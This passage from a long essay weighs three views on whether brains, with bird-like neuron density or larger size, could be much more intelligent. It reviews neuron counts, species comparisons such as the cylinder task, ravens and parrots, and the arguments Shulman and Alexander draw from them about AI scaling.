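This estimate supports the headroom view less than it might seem to. About one person in 44 is already two standard deviations above the average, so doubling the brain would give the average person an ability that many people have with a brain of normal size. That sounds more like diminishing returns. However, the estimate is fragile because it extrapolates a correlation among ordinary brains to a size far outside their range, and differences in brain size between individuals may have little to do with neuron number, as in mice. The increase from a chimpanzee-sized brain to a human one was only about one and a half doublings, and it came with a much bigger change in ability,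 though language and culture must account for part of that.

### The near-limit view

Douglas Fox, a science journalist, made the best-known case for this view in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), for which he interviewed neuroscientists and physicists. Hofman reaches a similar conclusion from the geometry of the cortex. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain can become more powerful by gaining neurons, by gaining connections, by sending signals faster or by packing smaller neurons more tightly.
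2. Each of these improvements costs energy, space, time or reliability, and the costs eventually outgrow the benefits.
3. Primates have already used the best way round this problem, which is to keep most neurons small, and some of their axons are about as thin as a working axon can be.
4. Evolution modifies the parts an animal already has and cannot start again with better ones.

Therefore more neurons or denser packing would add little to human intelligence, and eventually nothing.

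Avoiding one of these drawbacks tends to create another. A brain with more neurons is larger, so its signals have further to travel. Thicker axons would carry them faster, but Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fox that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. In Scientific American's *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), a podcast about the article, Fox explained that a million thicker axons would also push parts of the brain further apart, so signals would have to travel even further. Shrinking the neurons avoids that problem but makes them less reliable, since very thin axons fire by accident. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, thinks that axons in the grey matter of the cortex are already close to the minimum.

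Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, argues that some apparent signs of intelligence in large brains are only ways of coping with size. Large brains have more specialised areas than small ones, and their two hemispheres divide the work. Both arrangements reduce the need for long connections, so a large brain may have them whether or not they make the animal more intelligent.

Studies of people suggest that economizing on long connections in the brain reduces cognitive ability. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel's group found that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore's group found a similar pattern for working memory in 29 people. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from a small sample, but they fit the idea that communication is a bottleneck.

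Fox uses the primate counts as evidence for a limit, although they are also central to the case against one. He thinks small neurons gave primates an edge, but that noise in the axons prevents much further improvement. The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson from the same article. In Overcoming Bias' *Whence Better Brains?*, he concluded that "raw brain hardware" had mattered more in the history of intelligence than he had thought, and that humans probably needed only minor changes in brain organisation. The two readings are compatible, because better hardware can explain most of the past improvement even if little more is possible.

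Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, gave Fox another reason to expect little improvement. He says the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it is often because there is not much left to improve.

But these lineages have not reached the same neuron density. A crow and a monkey may have similar circuits, yet the crow has several times as many neurons per gram of tissue. Fox's article appeared five years before the first survey of neuron numbers in birds, so the scientists he interviewed could not consider those counts. Their argument about noise may still hold, but they would now have to explain why noise allows a rook's density and not a higher density in primates.

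How close the limit is depends on what one measures. Hofman describes a model by Peter Cochrane and two colleagues in which the amount of information a human-type brain can process in a given time peaks at about twice the present brain volume. Prothero and Sundsten considered the folds of the cortex. Nerve fibres enter and leave each fold through an opening at its base, and in their model the total area of these openings is greatest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Hofman's own model concerns the space left for structures below the cortex. The table compares these limits with a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres.

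| What reaches its limit | Brain volume | Multiple of human volume |
|---|---|---|
| Information processed in a given time | about 2,800 cm³ | 2 |
| Openings between the folds and the white matter | 2,800 cm³ | 2 |
| Space for structures below the cortex | 3,500 cm³ | 2.5 |
| Space for anything except the cortex | 8,750 cm³ | 6 |

Only Cochrane's model estimates performance directly. It puts the human brain 20 to 30% below the optimum, so doubling its volume would improve its performance by about 25 to 43%. A brain can therefore be half the ideal size and still perform fairly close to the optimum. This helps explain how Hofman can say that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence while also putting the maximum at two to three times their brain volume.

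All of these estimates assume that a bigger brain would keep the present design, though Hofman accepts that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve. They are also limits on volume, not neuron number. A human-sized brain with tissue like a rook's would be well below every volume in the table, even though it would have many more neurons than a human brain has. Hofman's concern about wiring would still apply, because the extra neurons would need connections, which take up space. His curves cannot show how much space.

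People who hold this view also disagree about what happens at the limit. Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard barrier like the speed of light, and expects each further investment to bring a smaller gain. Hofman thinks that a brain beyond the critical size would become less efficient as it grew. Laughlin's version is easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing where the peak is.

### The circuits view

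Much of the support for the circuits view comes from research on animal behaviour, including insects. In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven ask what large brains are for, given how much insects can do with tiny ones. Logan, Avin and colleagues, in *Beyond Brain Size* (2018), criticise attempts to explain intelligence across the animal kingdom with a single measure of the brain. Barron and Mourmourakis (2024), in *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, want researchers to test models of neural networks against the wiring of real brains. Together they make this case:

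1. Very small networks can produce abilities that people regard as signs of intelligence, such as counting and selective attention.
2. Much of the extra tissue in a large brain repeats circuits that a smaller brain already has.
3. Two brains with the same number of neurons can differ in their connections, their chemistry and what they have learned, and a neuron count records none of this.
4. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that works equally well for all species, and the link between neuron number and ability gets weaker as researchers compare more varied animals.

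Therefore a neuron count cannot show how close a brain is to a limit on intelligence.

Chittka and Niven see some use in extra neurons. They say that repeated circuits make the senses more precise, add detail to perception, allow more work in parallel and increase storage, but they doubt that this produces new kinds of behaviour. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka compares many large brains to computers with bigger hard drives but not necessarily better processors.

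Quantity and quality may not be so separate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (2025), Alexander argues that more storage would explain why an animal with more neurons remembers more, but not why it should be better at an unfamiliar puzzle that it has a minute to solve. His best guess comes from research on artificial neural networks. A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each neuron has to represent several concepts, and the overlap causes errors. More neurons reduce the overlap, so a search for the answer can go further before errors ruin it. If brains work this way, more of the same tissue could improve reasoning as well as memory. Alexander presents the idea as speculation, and nobody has shown that it explains differences between species.

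Chittka and Niven also attribute large brains partly to large neurons, which they think large animals need for basic physical reasons. The elephant's cortex fits this explanation well. But neurons in large primates are only a little bigger than those in small ones, so whatever requires large neurons in a large body doesn't apply to most of the primate brain.

The best evidence that small differences in circuits matter comes from cases where an animal's abilities change but its brain size does not. Logan and colleagues give the example of FOXP2, a gene that people need for normal language. The human version of its protein differs in two places from the version in other mammals. When researchers gave mice the human version, it altered the development of certain cells deep in the forebrain and improved the animals' performance on some learning tasks, without grossly changing brain size. A change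 like that would not show up in the brain's weight, and might well not show up in its neuron count.

Intelligence is at least as hard to measure as brains are. Logan and colleagues discuss a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To apply it to an animal, a researcher would have to know the animal's goals and test it in many settings, but most studies use a few laboratory tasks. Field observations can also mislead. No one has reported wild rooks making or using tools, yet captive rooks are very good at both, so a ranking based on tool use in the wild would put them much too low.

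Logan and colleagues direct most of their criticism at brain size, and counting neurons addresses some of it. They use neuron counts to show why brains of equal mass are not equivalent. They also mention Herculano-Houzel's argument that the number of cortical neurons predicts scores on self-control tests better than brain size does. Counting neurons is therefore an improvement on weighing brains, but it doesn't supply the missing information on wiring or make intelligence easier to measure.

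The circuits view also allows that the number of neurons matters. Honeybees show that some clever behaviour needs few neurons, but they don't show that a bee with the right wiring could do everything a raven can. Barron and Mourmourakis themselves expect both the structure and the size of a network to affect what it can do. If wiring matters a great deal, a brain might do better with the same number of neurons connected differently, and we couldn't detect that headroom by counting neurons.

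### Where Herculano-Houzel stands

Writers on all sides use Herculano-Houzel's counts, but her own position doesn't match any of the three views exactly. She agrees with Alexander and Shulman that the number of cortical neurons matters a great deal and that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, but she does not conclude that there is unlimited room for more.

Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argue in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* that food limited how many neurons a primate could have. Raw food provides few calories per hour of feeding, so a great ape can support a very large body or more neurons, but not both. They think human ancestors probably overcame this limit, and Herculano-Houzel credits cooking.

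This is a limit on neuron number, and a change of diet can move it. The limits that Fox describes come from the physics of axons, so better food would not remove them. Herculano-Houzel's position is closer to Shulman's on this point, because both explain the size of existing brains by what animals could support. But a brain whose size was limited by food could be close to a physical limit or far from it, and we can't tell which from her argument about feeding.

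### The counts in arguments about AI

Alexander concluded his 2019 post by saying he saw no particular reason for AI researchers to imitate the primate cortex, since birds do well without one like it. He also suggested that if AI systems ever did the same thing as animal brains, their abilities might grow roughly in proportion to computing power, which he expected to increase tenfold every 5 to 12 years. A giraffe has about a tenth as many cortical neurons as a human, so a single tenfold increase would correspond to the difference between them.

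His point about structure is modest and seems right, provided that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons are about equally capable. AI Impacts' *Primates vs birds* makes a related argument. If primates had turned out to be far more intelligent than birds with as many neurons, that would have suggested that an intelligent brain is hard to design, as well as taking a lot of energy to run. Equal performance removes this reason to think the design is hard, though it does not show that it is easy.

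The suggestion about computing power has less support. Ranking animals from giraffe to human can show that more neurons go with more ability, but it can't show how much ability each additional neuron adds. The ranking would be the same whether that amount was rising steeply or had fallen almost to zero.

Shulman compares a larger brain to a larger AI model and a longer childhood to a longer period of training, and notes that AI systems have improved consistently with both. The constraints that kept other animals from scaling up, such as the risk of being eaten before maturity, do not apply to AI. In a dangerous environment, the disadvantage of a longer childhood grows exponentially, whereas the cost of a longer training run rises roughly in proportion to the computing power it uses.

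He illustrates the difference with Chinchilla scaling, a result from the AI company DeepMind on how much data a model of a given size should learn from. By that standard, a brain of human size should get many millions of years of education. Shulman infers that animals are badly undertrained by the standards of AI, although they learn more efficiently. Patel drew the general conclusion in the interview that if scale made human minds powerful, and the obstacles that stopped other animals don't apply to neural networks, those networks should keep getting more intelligent.

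Shulman's conclusion about AI requires that greater scale raised intelligence up to the human level and that the obstacles beyond that level are biological, as Fox's limits are. It does not require that biological brains could become smarter. *link the limits of intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Fox is not discussing how smart a machine made from different materials could be. Someone could accept everything in his article and still agree with Shulman about AI.

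In 2018, Logan and colleagues used AI to support a different conclusion. They wrote that large artificial networks were difficult to train, needed a great deal of data and often failed without the right algorithm, and suggested that large biological brains might face similar difficulties. Five years later, Shulman could cite repeated gains from larger models. Experience has supported his view that large networks can learn, but better algorithms contributed to those gains, which partly supports Logan and colleagues' argument.

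Another problem with comparing neurons to AI models is that researchers usually measure a model's size by its parameters, most of which set the strength of connections between artificial neurons. Astral Codex Ten treats parameters and neurons as related quantities, but the closest equivalent of a parameter in a brain is a synapse. If synapses are about equally dense in all brains, as the limited evidence suggests, a capuchin monkey has more than three times as many as a raven, although the two have similar numbers of neurons in the cortex and pallium. The raven's brain would then correspond to a much smaller model, and its success would be evidence of efficient design rather than of the benefits of scale.

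### Three questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about whether the number of neurons predicts ability. The headroom view depends on neuron number predicting ability, because extra neurons are the only thing that denser tissue is certain to provide. The near-limit view is compatible with a weaker relationship. Roth, for example, thinks that intelligence depends on both the number of cortical neurons and the speed at which they work, so a large brain with slow connections could lose part of its advantage. The circuits view implies many exceptions, especially between distantly related animals. Giving the same tasks to birds and mammals with known neuron counts can help decide between the three views.

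It also matters whether a larger brain could keep the same high density of neurons. Alexander's comparison between crows and monkeys shows what dense tissue can do in a brain of a few grams. In a brain a hundred times heavier, some axons would have to be much longer, and if they also had to be thicker, they would take up some of the space saved by small neurons. The ostrich's low density could be an early sign of this problem, or it could be low because an ostrich has little use for more neurons.

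Mammals may have low neuron density because their cortex needs large neurons to work, in which case the rook's density has little bearing on what mammals could achieve. Or they may have inherited a way of building brains that was good enough without the pressure to save weight that flying puts on birds. Primate neurons stayed small, so at least some of the low density in other large mammals was avoidable.

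## Whether neuron number predicts cognitive ability across species

If the headroom view is right, species with more cortical or pallial neurons should be more capable. Testing this requires neuron counts and a measure of ability that works for many species. Researchers used brain size in the first large comparisons of ability because few neuron counts existed. Herculano-Houzel and others later tested whether neuron counts fit the ability data better than brain size.

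### Brain size and ability in primates

Deaner and colleagues (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, pooled published experiments to test whether some primates do better than others across tasks. Primates suited this purpose because psychologists had tested them often and few were known to have a special talent for one kind of problem. Such talents would distort a general ranking. For example, a bird that hides food may be excellent at remembering places but average at other tasks.

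Some primates did consistently rank higher than others. In 2007 the same group compared the rankings with eight measures of brain size, as Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports. Whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted ability well. Measures that corrected for body size did not, which is further evidence against using the encephalization quotient to predict cognitive ability.

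Neuron density varies so little among primates that ranking them by brain mass gives nearly the same order as ranking them by neuron number, so this result can't show which of the two matters. To separate them, researchers have to compare groups with very different neuron densities, such as primates and birds.

Deaner did not think brain size could be the whole explanation. He pointed to elephants and whales, and noted that men have larger brains on average than women, although their IQs do not consistently differ. He suspected that some of the tissue in a large brain only serves a larger body.

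### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

In the largest experimental comparison, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The researcher then swaps in a transparent tube. The animal passes if it goes round to an open end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one container and then watches the researcher move the food to another. It fails if it looks in the first container.

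Absolute brain volume best predicted success, and brain size relative to body size had no significant effect across the whole sample. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds, so the result might mostly reflect the primates.

Kabadayi and colleagues repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, giving each bird ten trials. The table covers the high-scoring species with available neuron counts and combines those counts with scores from this study and MacLean's. The ape counts are estimates or predictions.

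| | Score | Brain volume | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 cm³ | 6–7 billion |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ | 1.2 billion |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 cm³ | 8 billion |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 cm³ | 0.5 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 cm³ | 1.1 billion |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 cm³ | 9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 80% | 89 cm³ | 1.7 billion |

Brain volume does not predict these results, since the jackdaws did better than the gorillas with brains about a ninety-fourth of the size. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, saw neuron number as a way to reconcile the crows' scores with the apes'. Herculano-Houzel made the full case in 2017, arguing that the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium predicts performance across species better than any other measure of the brain. The two cylinder-task studies tested 39 species between them, but nobody had counted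 the neurons of several of these species, so the part of her case that uses the task rests on fewer than 39.

Herculano-Houzel, in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, urges researchers to stop using brain size as a predictor of cognitive ability. She also thinks correcting for body mass adds noise.

Crows and apes differ less in neuron number than in brain volume, but the difference is still large. The gorilla has about 94 times the jackdaw's brain volume and about 18 times its neurons. Within the table, neuron number has essentially no relation to score (the rank correlation is about −0.06). The gorilla has the most neurons but comes second to last, and the rhesus monkey comes last despite having more neurons than either bird. This is too harsh a test of Herculano-Houzel's claim, because nearly all of these species are top scorers. Species with far fewer neurons tended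 to do worse. The zebra finch, for example, has about 60 million pallial neurons and was not in the top ten.

Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, point out that the earlier comparison of primates and birds did not rule out shared ancestry as the cause of the trend. Apes are close relatives, so four apes with many neurons and high scores are not four independent pieces of evidence.

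### Parrots that fail and cats that pass

Parrots were a good test of the hypothesis because researchers could predict the result in advance. Large parrots have at least as many pallial neurons as crows, so they should do about as well on the cylinder task. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, tested 38 parrots of four species. They passed 45% of the trials, compared with an average of 96% for the crows. The great green macaw did best, at 59%, although its close relative, the blue-and-yellow macaw, has nearly four times as many pallial neurons as the jackdaw.

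The researchers concluded that their results did not support the neuron hypothesis, but they also looked for faults in the task. Parrots explore objects with their beaks, and the scoring counted any touch on the tube as a failure. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food, the great green macaws' score rose to 77% and the blue-throated macaws' to 67%. African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws stayed at about 35%. The birds tested from those two species were all only a year old, though the researchers found no statistical effect of age.

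Inexperience with transparent surfaces may also explain the parrots' poor performance. They improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were learning something about the tube. Kabadayi's team had earlier noticed the same pattern in four of MacLean's seven bird species, whereas their own crows had known transparent materials since they were young. But the parrots also had experience with a transparent surface, because they had spent two months working with people through holes in a Plexiglas panel.

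Cats provide even better evidence that the task measures more than self-control. In *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018) gave eight pet cats four versions of the tube. The cats passed 98.75% of trials with a large glass tube, more than gorillas, bonobos or jackdaws, but 73.75% with a small plastic one, fewer than rhesus monkeys or dogs. The same cats, with the same number of neurons, therefore ranked near the top of the tested species with one tube and outside the top ten with the other.

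In follow-up experiments, the difference depended on the position of the food and the size of the opening. The cats went round a transparent barrier in 47 to 63% of trials when the food touched it, and in at least 95% when the food was 4.5 centimetres or more behind it. A comparison across species has to use tubes of different sizes for a sparrow and a gorilla, so some of the variation in MacLean's scores could come from the equipment. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird also performed well, which its brain size would not have predicted.

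Whether to call this ability self-control is also disputed. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects that MacLean's tasks do not reveal how self-control evolved. Psychologists usually reserve the term for giving up a small reward now to get a bigger one later. Going round a tube only requires an animal to hold back a movement that wouldn't have worked. Parrots, crows and apes all do well on tests where they must wait for a better reward. Parrots are unlikely to have the harder kind of restraint but lack the simpler kind, so the tube is probably a poor measure of what they can do.

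The A-not-B task is no better, because each animal had a single trial, nine species did not take the test, and searching a third container that had never held food apparently counted as a failure of self-control. Kabadayi's team left the task out for these reasons and noted that New Caledonian crows did better on it after practice in following human hands. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* finds that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the task, but the analysis included only three birds and one rodent, too few to show that birds or rodents in general can't do it.

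These objections weaken the evidence for neuron number as well as the evidence against it. If the parrots' low scores reflect the tube test more than the parrots' cognitive ability, the crows' high scores are weak evidence too. Herculano-Houzel partly answers this by distinguishing capability from ability. She thinks neuron number sets how much information a brain could process, while practice, environment and culture determine what an animal does with that capability. This distinction is sensible and fits the effect of experience on these tests, but it also makes her hypothesis harder to refute, because any species that scores below its neuron count might have unused capability.

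### Ravens on a test built for apes

Results from a varied set of tasks should depend less on the quirks of any one task. Pika and colleagues adapted for birds a test battery that Esther Herrmann's group had designed to compare apes with children. It has nine physical tasks and six social ones. In one physical task, the researcher hides food under one of three cups and rotates the tray. In another, the bird has to pull an intact string of wool rather than a cut one. The social tasks include following a person's gaze and using a person's pointing to find food.

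The team tested eight ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one stopped taking part in the second round. The birds had already reached their full level of performance at four months. Older ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans in tasks about quantities, causes, social learning, communication and what the researchers call theory of mind. The team does not list spatial tasks among the similarities, and it reports that the ravens had difficulty with some of the tasks.

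Eight birds is a small sample, and these came from only four families. The experimenters had also raised them by hand, which may have helped them in tasks that depend on reading human gestures. Many of the individual tests consisted of six trials with two choices each, so a bird that guesses has a 34% chance of getting at least four right. Even with seven birds and 42 trials in total, chance can move a score by 15 percentage points. Combining tasks reduces this problem, but a finding of "no difference" between ravens and apes still does not rule out a fairly large one.

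Small samples matter less in the cylinder task because the birds' scores varied little. All five ravens passed all ten trials, and no jackdaw passed fewer than eight. Testing more ravens would probably not have changed that result much.

More seriously, the battery may not distinguish species that differ in neuron number. Pika and colleagues mention a study by Schmitt and colleagues in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons did about as well on the battery as great apes. Baboons have about 2.9 billion cortical neurons, less than half the estimate for chimpanzees. If a twofold difference among primates has little effect on scores, a raven's success doesn't show that it matches an ape in overall cognitive ability. It may show only that both have enough neurons for these tasks.

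Ravens also appear to plan. In one well-known experiment, they passed up a small piece of food for a tool they could use later to get better food. In 2018 the ethologist Johan Lind asked whether this requires any thought about the future. He simulated animals that learn only by association, so that an object gains value if it has led to food before. A tool that had opened a box of food became valuable in itself, and the simulated animals chose it over a small reward, much as real ravens and apes had done.

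Lind's simulation shows that the experiments can't rule out that ravens plan this way, but not that they do. It applies equally to apes, so it doesn't undermine the similarity between them and ravens. But we can no longer assume that both must have a sophisticated ability that requires a billion neurons. A larger network might still learn more associations, or learn them faster, in which case neuron number would matter for learning even if ravens don't imagine the future.

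### New behaviour in wild birds

Sol Rueda and colleagues used observations of wild birds instead of laboratory tasks. Their data came from more than 4,400 reports of birds eating unfamiliar foods or finding food in new ways, published in 204 ornithology journals between 1960 and 2020. A report qualified if the observer described the behaviour in words such as "novel" or "unusual". The team compared the number of innovations in each species with its neuron counts. They had neuron counts for 111 species, but the main analysis used 99 because it left out owls, whose behaviour at night few people see.

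The number of reports about a bird species depends partly on how many people watch it, so the researchers adjusted for the number of scientific papers on each species, the size of its range, its migration habits and whether it lives in cities or on islands. They also accounted for how closely the species are related, which the earlier comparison of crows and primates had not done.

Birds with more neurons innovated more, especially by using new techniques, which researchers assume is more demanding than trying a new food. The relationship held after adjusting for body mass. Neurons in the pallium predicted innovation best, followed by those in the cerebellum and then the brainstem. These results are the best evidence that neuron number matters, because they cover many species and situations, and because the brainstem serves as a control. If innovation depended only on the size of the nervous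 system, brainstem neurons should have predicted it equally well.

It is less clear that neuron number predicts cognitive ability better than brain size does. The researchers found that absolute and relative brain size together account for about 80% of the variation in pallial neuron numbers among these birds. A species with many pallial neurons therefore usually has a brain that is large both in absolute terms and relative to its body, and it is hard to tell from the data which of the three explains its behaviour.

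For some large birds, neuron count is a better guide to cognitive ability than brain weight. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, innovation in birds follows relative brain size but not absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus, bustards and turkeys have big brains but seem to innovate little. Neuron counts offer an explanation, because an ostrich has fewer pallial neurons than a crow, and a turkey fewer than a starling, despite having a heavier brain.

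Reputation is an unreliable standard, however. *Behavioral flexibility* describes the reports behind this kind of research as anecdotal, and people may expect less of an emu than of a crow. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* finds that members of the group that includes emus and ostriches can solve an unfamiliar feeding puzzle.

Among the wild birds, innovation became less frequent as neuron density rose, which goes against a common reading of the counts. This is because the smallest brains usually have the densest tissue, so a tiny songbird can have more neurons per gram than a crow but far fewer in total. Dense tissue helps a bird innovate only if the bird also has enough of it.

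### Which neurons to count

The total number of neurons in a brain is a poor measure of intelligence, because a species such as the elephant can have a very large number of them in its cerebellum. In the University of Barcelona's *Quantification of neuron numbers in over hundred avian species*, Louis Lefebvre, who worked on the innovation study, suggests looking at the number of neurons in the pallium instead.

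The elephant has 5.6 billion cortical neurons, which places it between the baboon and the chimpanzee. Many people who work with elephants would find that ranking reasonable, but elephants failed one of MacLean's tasks. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel considers whether they were just bored, then proposes that they lack enough neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

Nobody has counted the elephant's prefrontal neurons. The prefrontal region has about 8% of a primate's cortical neurons, and the same share of an elephant's would be roughly 450 million, more than three times the rhesus monkey's 136 million. Her explanation requires the elephant to have fewer than the monkey, so its share would have to be below 2.4%. That is possible, since elephants are only distantly related to primates. For now, though, the prefrontal explanation is a guess made after the test,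 and a badly designed test is at least as likely an explanation.

Whales should be the most informative case, but they are currently the least informative. The hypothesis predicts that a pilot whale has more than twice the cognitive capacity of a human if it has 37 billion cortical neurons, but roughly that of a baboon if it has about 3 billion. No whale has taken the cylinder task, and it is hard to imagine a version that would be fair to one. Mortensen and colleagues, who reported the 37 billion, warned against reading much into correlations between neuron numbers and cognitive performance across distantly related groups. Choosing the lower count because whales don't seem cleverer than people would be a mistake, because it would assume the hypothesis that the count is supposed to help test.

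Ströckens and colleagues think the crows' abilities depend partly on associative neurons, so counting these might be an even better measure. The ostrich has 69% as many pallial neurons as a hooded crow but only 52% as many associative ones, so the associative count separates the two birds more clearly. The pigeon fits less well, because it has about a quarter of the ostrich's associative neurons, yet there is no good evidence that ostriches are cleverer. This may reflect a gap in testing, since pigeons are standard laboratory animals and ostriches are not. To use this measure, researchers would also have to agree on which regions count as associative in birds and in mammals.

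Insects have neither a cortex nor a pallium. A honeybee's entire brain has about a million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the number in a raven's pallium. Yet besides counting, honeybees can sort pictures of faces into categories and tell "same" from "different", according to Live Science's account of Chittka and Niven's review.

Herculano-Houzel's hypothesis is consistent with this, because it concerns quantitative differences between animals with comparable brain structures. A raven may do many more such things than a bee, combine them more freely and learn them in fewer attempts. But since bees can do some of them, the interesting difference must be in range, speed or flexibility, and most of the tests described so far record only whether an animal passed.

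### Inferring the mind of *Tyrannosaurus*

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron counts for dinosaurs, whose cognition no one can test. She estimated each dinosaur's brain mass from the size of its brain cavity, then compared brain mass with body mass to decide whether the animal was more like a living bird or a living reptile. She used the scaling rule for that group to calculate the number of neurons in the dinosaur's telencephalon. She classed *Tyrannosaurus rex* with the birds and estimated that it had about as many neurons as a baboon. From this she inferred that it was probably long-lived and flexible in its thinking, and so an even more formidable predator than previously thought.

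Kai Caspar and colleagues disputed nearly every step of the argument in 2024. They estimated much lower neuron numbers for large predatory dinosaurs and argued that even correct numbers would be a poor guide to how an extinct animal behaved.

The estimate is very sensitive to assumptions about how much of the cavity the brain filled and which scaling rule it followed. Bird brains fill nearly all of the cavity, but in many large reptiles the brain fills half or less. By the figures in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, a gram of bird brain has on average about 3.5 times as many neurons as a gram of brain from a reptile of the same body mass. If the brain filled half of the cavity and followed the reptile rule, the estimate could fall by a factor of up to seven, from a baboon's 2.9 billion neurons to about 0.4 billion, close to the number in an emu's pallium.

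We can infer little about what *Tyrannosaurus* was like from this range, and even an exact neuron count would not let us safely infer its behaviour. Crows and large parrots have similar numbers of pallial neurons, but crows passed 96% of the trials in the cylinder task and parrots passed 45%. Researchers can change the test to find out what went wrong with living birds, but they can't do this with a fossil.

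Any argument about a brain that doesn't exist has the same weakness. Predicting the abilities of a human-sized brain with a rook's neuron density also requires choosing a scaling rule, applying it outside the range of the data and then converting neurons into intelligence. Unlike the dinosaur, this brain has no skull to provide physical evidence.

### What near-perfect scores hide

The cylinder task is too easy to show differences between animals that are good at it. Chimpanzees and ravens both scored 100%, and adult humans presumably would too, even though ravens have 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium and humans have 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Equal scores on this task therefore don't imply equal intelligence.

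A simple model shows how much such a test can hide. Suppose an animal's chance of passing a trial depends on how far its ability exceeds the difficulty of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An animal whose ability is four units above the task's difficulty passes 98.2% of trials, and one whose ability is eight units above it passes 99.97%. The second animal's margin is twice as large, but its average score is less than two percentage points higher, and in ten trials both will usually score ten.

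Small differences between high scores do not mean much either. The five ravens passed all 50 of their trials. If ravens' true pass rate were 94%, about one in 22 sets of 50 trials would still be perfect, assuming the trials are independent. The gorillas' 94.4% is therefore hard to distinguish from the ravens' perfect score. The cylinder task can help show which species have difficulty holding back a movement, but not how much an ape gains from having at least five times as many neurons as a raven.

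Learning speed would be a more useful measure, because it has no maximum score. Sol Rueda and colleagues cite a comparison of apes, crows and pigeons across five areas of cognition. In that comparison, neuron number poorly predicted the level the animals eventually reached, but it might predict how quickly they learned and how well they applied a rule to a new situation. Pigeons, with about 80 million pallial neurons, could often reach the same level eventually. If that pattern holds, tests that record only the final result have underestimated the value of extra neurons.

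Results from Herrmann's battery make it unclear whether humans provide the missing evidence at the upper end. Children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks and clearly better on the social ones. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes the same pattern when children are compared with both chimpanzees and orangutans. Children of that age already have essentially all of their cortical neurons, more than twice the estimated number for a chimpanzee, yet they showed no visible advantage in tracking hidden food or choosing the right tool.

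The children's brains were still immature, and the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, so this doesn't prove the neurons are useless for physical problems. But it suggests that much of the human advantage appears later, after years of learning from other people. Herrmann's group thinks humans have evolved particular skills for learning from and cooperating with others, rather than a general improvement in memory and reasoning.

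Adult humans can solve physical problems that no chimpanzee could, but they use language, tools and knowledge from earlier generations, so it is very hard to tell how much of the difference comes from neurons. Perhaps a brain needs a certain number of neurons to support language, and culture explains most of the remaining difference. In that case, another doubling of neurons would add much less than the step from chimpanzee to human did, because a species can acquire language only once. Or perhaps each addition to the cortex makes people better at using what their culture gives them, in which case another doubling could add a great deal.

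Comparisons between living species can't show which of these possibilities is right. Humans are the only species with language and, if the low whale counts are right, the only one with more than about 10 billion cortical neurons. Even if the trend across other animals correctly predicted human ability, it could level off just above the human neuron count.

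## Whether a large brain could be packed as densely as a bird's

Extra neurons can make an animal more intelligent only if its brain has room for them and their connections. The boldest version of the headroom view involves a hypothetical cortex as heavy as a human's, with tissue as dense as a crow's. Its neuron count is easy to calculate, but it is harder to tell whether such a brain would work, because the neurons would also need axons and synapses, and some would have to communicate quickly across long distances.

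### A raven's pallium at human size

Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, list 1.2 billion neurons for the raven's pallium. If the pallium makes up two thirds of the raven's 15-gram brain, it weighs 10 grams and has 120 million neurons per gram, compared with 135 to 197 million in the three smaller crow species. The human cortex weighs 1,233 grams, so at this density it would have

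1,233 × 120 million = 148 billion neurons

or nine times its actual 16.3 billion. The result depends on the assumed mass of the raven's pallium. If the pallium made up only half of the brain, the figure would be 197 billion.

Constant density is a generous assumption, since *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* finds that density generally falls as brains get larger. The power law M = aN^b allows for this. Starting from the raven and solving for the number of neurons gives

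N = 1.2 billion × (1,233 / 10)^(1/b)

With an exponent of 1.2, for example, the enlarged pallium would have 66 billion neurons. The table compares this with exponents from real animals.

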